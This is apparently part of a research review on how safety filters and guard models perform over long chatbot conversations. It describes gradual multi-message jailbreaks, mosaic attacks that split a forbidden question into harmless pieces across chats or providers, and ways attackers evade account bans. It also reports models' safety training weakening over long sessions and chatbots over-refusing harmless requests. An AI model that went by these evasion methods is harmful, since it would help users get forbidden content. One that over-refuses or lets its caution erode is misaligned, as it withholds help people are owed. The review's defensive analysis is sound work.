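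They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A weighted sum of the three measurements reached only 0.60. To catch 90% of the harmful sessions, it also had to flag two thirds of the harmless ones.

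People often change the subject in ordinary conversation. When Mishra and colleagues compared ordinary chats with gradual attacks of the same length, the weighted sum gave the ordinary chat the higher score about 92% of the time. The measure of revealed information had a different problem, because harmless test sessions about famous people such as Marie Curie mentioned more names and places than harmful sessions about invented people.

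A small neural network trained on these measurements and a few others did much better, with an AUROC of 0.993. Part of that improvement came from learning the templates. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased them, the AUROC fell to 0.829, though a version trained to ignore the type of attack still reached 0.919. When the team trained the network on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, the AUROC averaged about 0.65, and for some types the network ranked harmless sessions as riskier than harmful ones.

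### Three failures that are easy to confuse

When a long conversation ends badly, at least three different things may have gone wrong:

- The model's trained caution may have weakened. It might answer a request at message 200 that it would have refused at message 2, even if the user did nothing to bring this about.
- A filter may have read too little of the session. If it received only the last message, it had no way to connect that message with a threat made an hour earlier.
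- The user may have led the conversation step by step, choosing each message so that the next one would seem like a small addition.

One session can involve all three failures, but they need different remedies. Giving a filter more history doesn't make the model itself more cautious, and training the model on long conversations doesn't help a filter that never receives them. The difference also matters when judging the user, because only the last failure requires an intention to get around the rules.

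OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

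The same post describes a separate fault in the filters. In some cases, OpenAI's systems had failed to block content that they should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. That could help when a classifier gives a dangerous answer a middling score, but it wouldn't restore the caution the model had lost.

OpenAI is credible on this point because the admission is against its interest. But the post doesn't give a failure rate or the conversation length at which reliability starts to drop, so nobody can use it to estimate how much riskier the two-hundredth message is than the second.

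Research on deliberate attacks suggests one possible cause. A language model tends to continue the patterns in the text before it, including text it wrote itself, so an answer that goes slightly too far becomes part of the pattern for the next one. The same thing could happen in a conversation with a distressed person who isn't trying to manipulate the model, although evidence from attacks can't establish that it does.

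### How much of the conversation a filter reads

The obvious remedy for a filter with too little history is to give it the whole conversation. This costs more as the session grows. Suppose each exchange has 300 tokens and the session has 200 exchanges. A filter that reads each exchange once processes 60,000 tokens. If it starts again from the beginning after every exchange, it processes:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 300 × 20,100 = 6.03 million tokens

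That is about 100 times as many. A filter that stores its earlier calculations can avoid much of the repetition, but it has to keep them for every open conversation.

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tested a method that takes less compute. Kim removed the chatbot's answers and put the user's messages in a short list, which cut the average conversation from more than 3,000 tokens to about 175. Kim trained three guard models on these lists and also on full conversations, then tested them on 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several messages. The table gives the catch rates, averaged over three training runs.

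| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

Two of the three guards did better with full conversations. The third, Qwen3Guard, did far better with a bulleted list, but numbering the same messages instead cut its catch rate from 93.8% to 33.6%. Numbering doesn't change what the messages mean, so the large drop suggests that the guard had learned to rely on the format. Each guard trained on only 779 conversations, which may be too few to learn much beyond the format.

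These catch rates are also incomplete without false positive rates. SafeDialBench is a collection of attacks, so a guard that flagged nearly every long conversation would do very well on it.

Dropping the model's answers also removes the clearest sign that its caution is weakening. Kim argues that a user's intent shows mainly in the user's own messages, which is often true of an attack. But a list of those messages would look much the same whether the model had given a hotline number or harmful advice.

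### Tests in which length gives away the answer

Mishra and colleagues found a serious flaw in one source of data for comparing filters on long conversations. They examined 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe, a dataset of attacks spread over several messages. All 750 gradual attacks had three user messages, and all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group had one. A program that only counts messages can therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

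Another problem with the comparison group was that many of its conversations were direct requests for harmful material. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the full text, had an AUROC of only 0.66. It may well have detected harm in both groups, which the test counts as a failure. A high score on this data therefore shows very little about whether a system can detect accumulating harm.

To remove the effect of length, Mishra and colleagues compared the same 750 gradual attacks with 222 ordinary conversations that also had three user messages. These conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The table compares two small guard models on this test and on the team's generated sessions.

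| Guard model | AUROC, generated sessions | AUROC, CoSafe attacks and ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guards look equally good on the generated sessions, so a provider that relied on those sessions would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. On the other test, Qwen3Guard almost always ranked the attack above the ordinary chat, while Llama Guard did so only about 70% of the time.

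Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 is weaker evidence than it appears. The attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so a classifier might tell them apart partly by style. The paper describes the attacks as written by people, but they share a method and probably a style. The paper also reports that both guards would flag 100% of the ordinary chats at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. For Qwen3Guard, this contradicts the AUROC, because a score of 0.997 would mean a false positive rate of at most about 6% at that threshold. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or the team calculated them in different ways.

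The team's own network, trained only on generated sessions, still ranked conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919 on the CoSafe attacks. But at the threshold that had caught 90% of harmful generated sessions, it caught only 21% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 2% of the ordinary chats. A good ranking is useful only to a provider that can find the right threshold for its own traffic, which requires labelled examples of the harm it wants to catch.

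The benchmark by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik is a useful start because it controls for length, but most of it is synthetic. They ran the two guard models only on full transcripts. Also running them on one exchange at a time would have shown how much of the harm depends on earlier messages.

### Users who lead the conversation step by step

Gradual attacks begin with a harmless subject and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, often by asking the model to build on something it just wrote. Crescendo, an early automated method, succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro in its 2024 tests, according to Kim. Those models are long out of date, but newer work has found the same weakness in small open models.

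*TRACE* trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to assess the whole conversation before each answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, such as false claims of authority, appeals to urgency or a gradual change of subject. It then writes the best innocent explanation of the user's messages and the best malicious one, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. It uses these to set a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2 and cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

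The training data contained 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The researchers then ran seven automated multi-message attacks, each with 120 harmful goals that they had kept out of training. They also gave the model harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure over-blocking.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average | Harmless sensitive requests answered in full |
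|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, an earlier reasoning defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| *TRACE* | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR cut the success rate by more than half but also stopped the model from fully answering nearly half of the harmless requests. The newer defence was about twice as effective. Most encouragingly, the last column shows that it caused no measurable over-blocking on these tests.

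The system also detected more manipulation at roughly the right time. In the attack conversations, it found signs of manipulation at 4% of first messages and 85% of seventh messages. The rate stayed near zero throughout ordinary conversations, where it would also have risen if the system simply penalised length.

Five of the seven attack methods had contributed to the training data. These succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.6% for the two new ones, so the defence also works against unfamiliar attacks, though less well. All the attacks were in English, and none was designed to defeat this defence. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew its list of warning signs could write messages that avoid them. Most published defences did badly once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the overall average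 of 14.5%.

### One long conversation or many short attempts

A gradual attack succeeds more often than a single blunt request, but a conversation of ten messages gives the attacker ten chances to see what works. A fair comparison would be with ten separate requests.

*TRACE* includes results for both approaches on the same model. The single-message attack was AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that develops new jailbreaks by itself.

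| Attack | Success with no defence | Success against the trained defence |
|---|---|---|
| One message, up to 3 attempts | 67.5% | 11.7% |
| One message, up to 5 attempts | 81.7% | 21.7% |
| One message, up to 10 attempts | 90.8% | 38.3% |
| Seven multi-message attacks, range | 45.0–98.3% | 1.7–21.7% |

Ten single-message attempts succeeded more often than most of the multi-message attacks when there was no defence, and more often than all of them against the trained defence. The comparison isn't controlled, because the methods use different amounts of computation and count attempts differently. The defence had also trained on conversations, which may have made it better at stopping multi-message attacks. On a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, ten single-message attempts succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same kind of training, close to the multi-message average of 13.8%.

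Kim cites related evidence from an earlier project, which condensed whole attack conversations into single prompts. The condensed versions often worked better than the originals, with success rates up to 17.5% higher. If that holds generally, those attacks didn't need the gradual build-up, because they also worked when the model received everything at once.

Both results show that a fair comparison has to give both kinds of attacker the same number of messages, though neither shows that conversations give attackers no advantage. The results also give providers a reason to count failed attempts across an account's sessions, since an attacker who starts a new chat after every refusal never builds up a suspicious conversation.

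### Safety notes between conversations

Starting a new chat can hide a warning sign even when the user doesn't mean to hide it. Someone may mention suicidal thoughts one evening and ask about a medicine in a new chat the next morning. If the new chat has no record of the earlier one, the question looks ordinary.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial remedy. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long it should matter. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation.

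OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvements.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the change. If 50% is a relative improvement, the rate of safe responses might have risen from 20% to 30%, with the model still failing in 70% of test cases, or from 60% to 90%, with it failing in 10%. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so even with those rates, we couldn't tell how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

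OpenAI also rated the notes themselves. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note can affect unrelated conversations. A novelist who discussed a character's suicide, for example, might find ChatGPT unusually guarded the next day if the note left out that the character was fictional.

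OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes. This suggests the notes do little harm to most conversations. But if ChatGPT rarely uses a note, an average over everyday chats would barely change even if ChatGPT treated everyone with a mistaken note badly. The announcement gives no false positive rate for the notes.

The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and computer security. The problem there is different because someone looking for weapon instructions, unlike most people in distress, has a reason to hide the connection between two conversations and can do so by using a second account.

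### Forbidden results from permitted answers

In all the cases so far, a careful enough reader of the whole record could find the harm. Sometimes no such record exists because the user combines the pieces elsewhere.

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They write a forbidden text w as a structure S filled with permitted pieces:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Malicious software may consist of functions that ordinary programs also need. One function might encrypt files, as backup software does, and another might send a file to a server. A user can request each function in a separate conversation and combine them later. The filter approves every answer, which is correct under its policy. Isaac Asimov used the same idea in his fiction, where several robots together poison someone through actions that each seem innocent.

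The argument applies to every filter that judges each answer separately, even one that makes no mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could then ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, which would take 4,800 questions for a text of 600 characters at eight digits per character. The example shows how little a strict limit on answers can guarantee, but it isn't a practical way to get instructions. The model would have to work out the hidden text and report each digit correctly, and a filter on the user's messages could notice such strange requests.

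Ordinary mosaics also have practical limits, because the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. A model that supplies the alphabet gives the user no useful information, even though every forbidden text is made of permitted letters. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger has to be judged case by case. It is greatest when the pieces are hard to obtain but easy to assemble, and much smaller when the hard part is knowing the structure, as it would be for an untrained person trying to make a weapon.

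A second model can supply some of that missing skill. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested an attack in which the attacker's small model breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. A larger model, protected by filters, answers them, and the small model uses those answers to work out an answer to the original question.

In the gradual attacks described earlier, the attacker tries to make the protected model write something forbidden, and an output filter can still catch that final answer. Here the protected model never writes a forbidden answer, so the filter may have nothing to catch.

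### Measuring what an answer gives away

If no single answer breaks the policy, counting forbidden answers can't measure the damage. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the attacker learns. They use multiple-choice questions and compare the probability that the small model gives to the correct option before and after the attack:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown, and the factor in front makes the leakage larger when the attacker ends up confident. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

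The researchers took biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and kept those that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. They used the same guard to filter both the questions sent to the larger model and its answers. They then compared their method with PAIR, a program that rewrites a jailbreak until it works. A typical attack took six exchanges.

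| Method and small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Separate questions, Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR, Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Asking separate questions leaked more information in every comparison and set off fewer alarms. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, all except chemistry with Mistral. If the small model began by guessing among four options, a leakage of 0.95 would mean that its confidence in the right one rose from 25% to about 81%.

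The design favours the new method to some extent. The researchers chose questions that the filter already blocked, which puts a jailbreak at a disadvantage because it has to get the whole question past the same filter. Recognising the right option in a list is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous procedure. The baseline is what the small model knew on its own, so the results don't show how much an attacker would gain over someone with a textbook or a search engine. If the harmless answers are already in standard textbooks, blocking them would protect very little.

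The experiment shows that a low rate of flagged answers is poor evidence of safety against this kind of user. With the Llama model, the biology attacks were flagged about once in every 33 attempts.

### The cost of limiting leakage

A provider could try to guarantee that no attacker learns more than a fixed amount. Glukhov and colleagues define such a guarantee as an upper limit, ε, on the expected leakage from one answer, whatever the attacker asks and already knows. If the attacker can ask k questions in separate conversations, the limit on the total is:

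total leakage ≤ k × ε + extra leakage from combining answers

The last term is needed because two answers can reveal more together than separately. It is zero if the answers are independent in a certain mathematical sense.

One way to meet the limit is to withhold answers at random. The system returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing:

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer)

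If this exceeds 1, the system always answers. Suppose answering the worst question would leak 0.5, and the provider wants to leak at most 0.5 in total over ten questions. Ignoring the extra term, each answer may leak 0.05 on average, so t = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the system answers one question in ten. With the same limit over 100 questions, it could answer only one in a hundred.

Honest users get the same blank replies. If a blank reply is useless to them, the chatbot keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness on every subject where the provider applies the rule. Glukhov and colleagues offer this system as an illustration, and no provider could sell a chatbot that ignored nine questions out of ten.

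They also prove a more general limit on any method that meets the guarantee. The amount an honest user can learn from an answer is at most ε plus two other quantities. One depends on how far the user's question is from the nearest forbidden one, and the other is how much the answer would teach an attacker about permitted matters. Someone who asks about poetry loses little, because the answer brings nobody closer to a weapon. A medical student who asks how a toxin affects the body may lose a great deal, because an attacker would want the same facts.

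The theorem doesn't establish how large this loss is for a real chatbot. To calculate it, a provider would need to know what every possible attacker already believes and which of its answers would help them most. Even a better classifier wouldn't remove the conflict, because the student and the attacker may ask the same question, like the shopkeeper and the thief who both ask about shoplifting methods.

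A provider can ease the conflict by using information from outside the question, such as who the user is or what else the account has asked. Limiting the number of questions on sensitive subjects also reduces k. Both methods work only within one provider's records. An attacker who splits the questions between two providers' chatbots gets a separate allowance from each, and neither provider has the full set.

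## Why an accurate classifier can still leave users unsafe

Users can get past even an error-free filter by splitting their questions between providers. Real classifiers make mistakes, and a high test score gives little idea of how much harm those mistakes will do. Typical tests contain plenty of harmful text, score the classifier against labels that may be wrong, and include only one attempt at each request. In a real product, harmful conversations are rare, people can try again, and some errors matter far more than others.

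### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a 95% catch rate and a 0.5% false positive rate flags 95 of the harmful ones. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is only 1.9%. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

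When b is very small, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless f is very small too. An F1 score from a balanced test, in which half the texts are harmful, barely reflects this. In the table, the catch rate stays at 95% and only the false positive rate changes.

| False positive rate | F1 on a balanced test | False flags per million conversations | Precision in those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
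| 5% | 95.0 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 97.2 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 97.4 | 500 | 16% |

The first row describes a respectable research result. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built caught 95% of jailbreaks with a 5% false positive rate, in tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For half of the classifier's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless conversations. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would greatly improve the product but raise F1 by only 2.4 points.

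Real base rates can be this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the classifier in the table's middle row, precision would be about 9% for the first group and 2% for the second. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease.

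*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 3,000 randomly selected prompts that people had sent to Polish language models. Human reviewers then checked every prompt the guards flagged, judging each guard by its own policy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Guard model | Prompts flagged, out of 3,000 | Really harmful | Precision |
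|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 77.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.4% |

Llama Guard 3 8B had a precision of 99.3% on a different test, which had 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). The guard also wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless Polish prompts, compared with 5% of the harmless prompts in this test. But even with a 5% false alarm rate, its precision on the Polish prompts would have been only about 24%.

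Bielik Guard did best, but its own developers ran the comparison. Nobody checked the prompts that every guard let through, so the catch rates are unknown, and a guard can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. Bielik Guard's developers had raised its precision on these prompts from 67% to 78% by correcting a threshold, but the same correction reduced its catch rate from 70% to 56% on a separate test made up almost entirely of requests about crime.

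Scores on that second test can be misleading because its dataset is one-sided. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) point out in *Baszta* that 97% of its prompts concern crime, so a program that labels every text "crime" gets an F1 score of 0.91. When they used this test to choose thresholds for their own classifier, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. They had to choose the thresholds again using data that included safe text, and the classifier then caught less of the crime.

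A classifier with low precision can still be useful, because the right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake does. With 95 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, acting on all of them is worthwhile if acting on a correct flag prevents at least about 53 times as much harm as acting on a false one causes. Showing a helpline number to 5,000 people who didn't need it would probably meet that condition, but banning 5,000 innocent users probably wouldn't.

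### Raising the threshold

A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier may then miss most of the harmful items it used to catch. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Reasoning's Razor*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to reason before classifying text. At its normal threshold, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items on average, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. The catch rate fell to 46.0% when they held false positives to 5%, and to 13.8% at 1%. In the example of a million conversations, the strictest setting would still produce 10,000 false flags and catch only 14 of the 100 harmful conversations.

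Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at the strictest setting. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, the model first gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised this to 99% as it reasoned. If correct and mistaken flags all score 0.99, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same problem in a guard for images and text, where 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1.

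The average of 13.8% may make the model look worse than it is. If 2% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful, even a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 2%, and it can meet a 1% limit only by missing real harm. Chegini and colleagues also found that combining the scores from the two modes recovered much of each mode's strengths. So a provider can benefit from reasoning, but it should compare classifiers at the false positive rate it can accept, because ranking them by accuracy may give a different order.

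### Scores that change their meaning

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Among verdicts given with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most of the guards it tested, including three versions of Llama Guard, were overconfident. Calibration is still a problem. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an expected calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, which means its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. The error is 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces.

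Good calibration on a test can also disappear in live traffic, purely because harm is rarer there. Suppose scores are perfectly calibrated on a balanced test. A text that scores 0.99 then has odds of 99 to 1 of being harmful. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become:

99 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 1 / 101

The same score now means about a 1% chance of harm. This calculation assumes that harmful and harmless texts resemble their counterparts in the test, but in practice both also change.

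Such changes can greatly affect the false positive rate. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a false positive rate of 5%. On new items from the same dataset, the average rate was 5% to 6%, but on another dataset it was 17% to 20%. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on one dataset wrongly flagged 55% to 80% of the harmless items in another, depending on which of two models and which of its layers the researchers used. Setting a new threshold fixed the false positives, but the classifiers then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful items, so the scores no longer separated harmful items from harmless ones. Both studies tested classifiers for images combined with text, and text classifiers may be more stable.

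Training for calibration can help. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that decides alone when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the item to a person or a stronger model. In kinds of use that the developers hadn't tuned it for, the calibrated version decided about three quarters of the cases alone, compared with about two fifths for the uncalibrated one. Another approach is to train a second model to estimate whether the guard is right. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the estimates from the best pairing of guard and second model were off by about 21 percentage points on average on unfamiliar datasets, but they were still useful for ranking verdicts from most to least reliable.

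### When the labellers disagree

Catch rates and calibration errors both depend on labels, and people often disagree about how to label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task, such as by judging a whole exchange when they should judge only the answer. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. Or labellers may understand the policy the same way but disagree about what is harmful.

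Better checking can fix misunderstandings, and clearer wording can fix a vague policy, but neither can settle a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues criticise the usual majority vote because it treats all three problems alike and can silence minority views.

How much people disagree depends on the question. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applied a written safety policy to nine sets of chatbot answers. On average, all three agreed on 87.7% of the answers. They agreed on every answer in two of the sets but on only 64% in another. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT had responded well to people in distress, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A classifier that matched one clinician perfectly would still seem wrong to another in about a quarter of cases.

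Some developers remove disputed examples. When Choi and colleagues built their specialist dataset, they kept an item only if at least two of three language models put it in the same category, which excluded 4.8% of the generated items. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the cases that a deployed filter would find hardest. Wróbel and colleagues kept the disagreement by training Bielik Guard on the percentage of volunteers who chose each category, so a text that two thirds of them considered hateful got a different label from one that all of them did. Hate speech was still the model's weakest category, with an F1 score of 0.63 compared with 0.89 for sexual content.

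### A hundred tries

Even when the labels are right, a filter's average catch rate doesn't measure how likely a persistent person is to get past it eventually. Someone with a 1% chance of getting past the filter on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

Real tries are not independent. Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a disguise that always works, and the others know none and never find one. The average miss rate is still 1%, but only 1% of attackers succeed, however often they try. An attacker who adjusts after each failure can have a much higher chance of success than 63%.

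Account bans reduce the number of tries. If the provider bans an account at its third flag, someone with a 1% chance per try has only about a 3% chance of success. With 34 accounts, the chance rises to 64%, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Bans can also lock out innocent people. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a user collects three false flags, on average, in 600 harmless conversations. A provider therefore has to consider how long someone has used the service and how serious the flags were.

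Errors that two layers share push the result the other way. Suppose the chatbot's training fails to stop 10% of attacks and a separate filter misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues multiply failure rates in this way when they estimate how often an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes their detector. Multiplying is correct only if the detector catches successful jailbreaks as often as unsuccessful ones. If both layers fail at the same rate m and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both fail is:

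m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks (m = 0.1) and their errors have a moderate correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7% of attacks, nearly four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Over 100 attempts that are independent of each other, this correlation raises the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to 98%. Layers are especially likely to share errors if they were trained on the same examples or built from the same underlying model.

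### A missed insult and a missed recipe

A catch rate also counts every miss equally. In the invented example below, two filters each receive 90 requests for insults and 10 for weapons recipes.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Insults caught, out of 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Recipes caught, out of 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Overall catch rate | 95% | 90% |
| Remaining harm, if one recipe equals 1,000 insults | 5,000 | 10 |

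Filter A has the better catch rate but is much more dangerous. The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary, but Filter B leaves less harm whenever a recipe counts as more harmful than two insults.

Developers can report severity separately instead of choosing a weight. *BanglaShield* (2026), a paper on a classifier for prompts in Bangla, gives each unsafe prompt one of three severity levels. It reports how often a classifier rates an unsafe prompt as safe and how often it rates the severity too low. It also counts how often a seriously harmful prompt gets past the classifier and the chatbot complies, since a missed prompt does little damage if the chatbot refuses.

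For some subjects, the provider can choose between the two kinds of error fairly easily. Dangerous help with chemical weapons, for example, is a narrow area that experts can describe in advance. A miss could contribute to many deaths, while a false alarm usually delays a chemistry student, so a provider can reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent one miss.

Self-harm is much harder to moderate. "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" could come from a person in danger, a novelist writing dialogue or a researcher quoting an interview. Blocking the sentence would hinder the novelist and the researcher, and could make the person in danger feel rejected at the worst moment. A false alarm can also do harm, such as when someone who wants to talk about a friend's death gets only a crisis message.

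Users' safety therefore also depends on what the product does after the classifier flags a message. Wróbel and colleagues argue that people with such thoughts need "support, not silence", and designed Bielik Guard so that a product can respond to a flag with a helpline number. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the harmful details, calm the conversation and guide the user towards help. OpenAI's earlier post about safeguards weakening in long chats also described giving a partial or general answer in place of unsafe detail.

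Testing whether a chatbot keeps users safe requires judging its whole responses. OpenAI had clinicians compare answers in 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. On a separate automated test, 91% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% failure rate on that test doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

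### Who pays for over-blocking

A product can also fail people by withholding help they should have. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested 14 models on 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, for a marketing course. For each request, the team listed the harmless facts the user needed, then counted how many the model supplied.

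The models' first answers supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of those facts. When the first message also stated the innocent purpose, they supplied between 25.1% and 72.1%. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 31.4% to 63.2%. The models could therefore have supplied much of the missing information, but they withheld it because the request looked suspicious.

Users could recover much of the loss by explaining themselves over several messages, which eventually got them 37% to 75% of the facts. Complaining or rephrasing without an explanation got them only 15% to 50%. But anyone can give a false explanation, such as claiming to be taking a marketing course. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means harmful, GPT-5.4's worst answer averaged 1.4 at first and 2.7 after explanations. For one Qwen model, the average rose from 1.5 to 3.9. Part of these increases arises because longer conversations contain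 more answers, and so more chances for a bad one.

This experiment used simulated users, and language models judged the answers. The results also reflect the chatbots' own caution, so a separate filter might add further losses. Evidence from real users, such as the Reddit complaints that Gao and colleagues analysed, shows what frustrates people but not how often it happens.

Separate guards differ greatly in how much harmless text they block. *Safety Reconstructed* tested them on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table compares the share of these prompts each guard let through with its average F1 score on six tests of harmful and harmless text.

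| Guard model | Alarming but harmless prompts let through | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8% | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.9% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.9% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma rarely blocks harmless prompts, but at its standard threshold it also lets through much harmful text. Granite Guardian blocks nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts and still has a lower F1 score than most of the others. So some guards are worse overall, and catching more harm doesn't always require blocking more harmless prompts. WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same F1 score, yet WildGuard blocks nearly twice as many harmless prompts.

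False alarms affect some users more than others. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average, with seven kinds of task weighted equally. The detector flagged no programming or school mathematics questions but 3% to 6% of Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so a programmer would hardly notice it while other users might.

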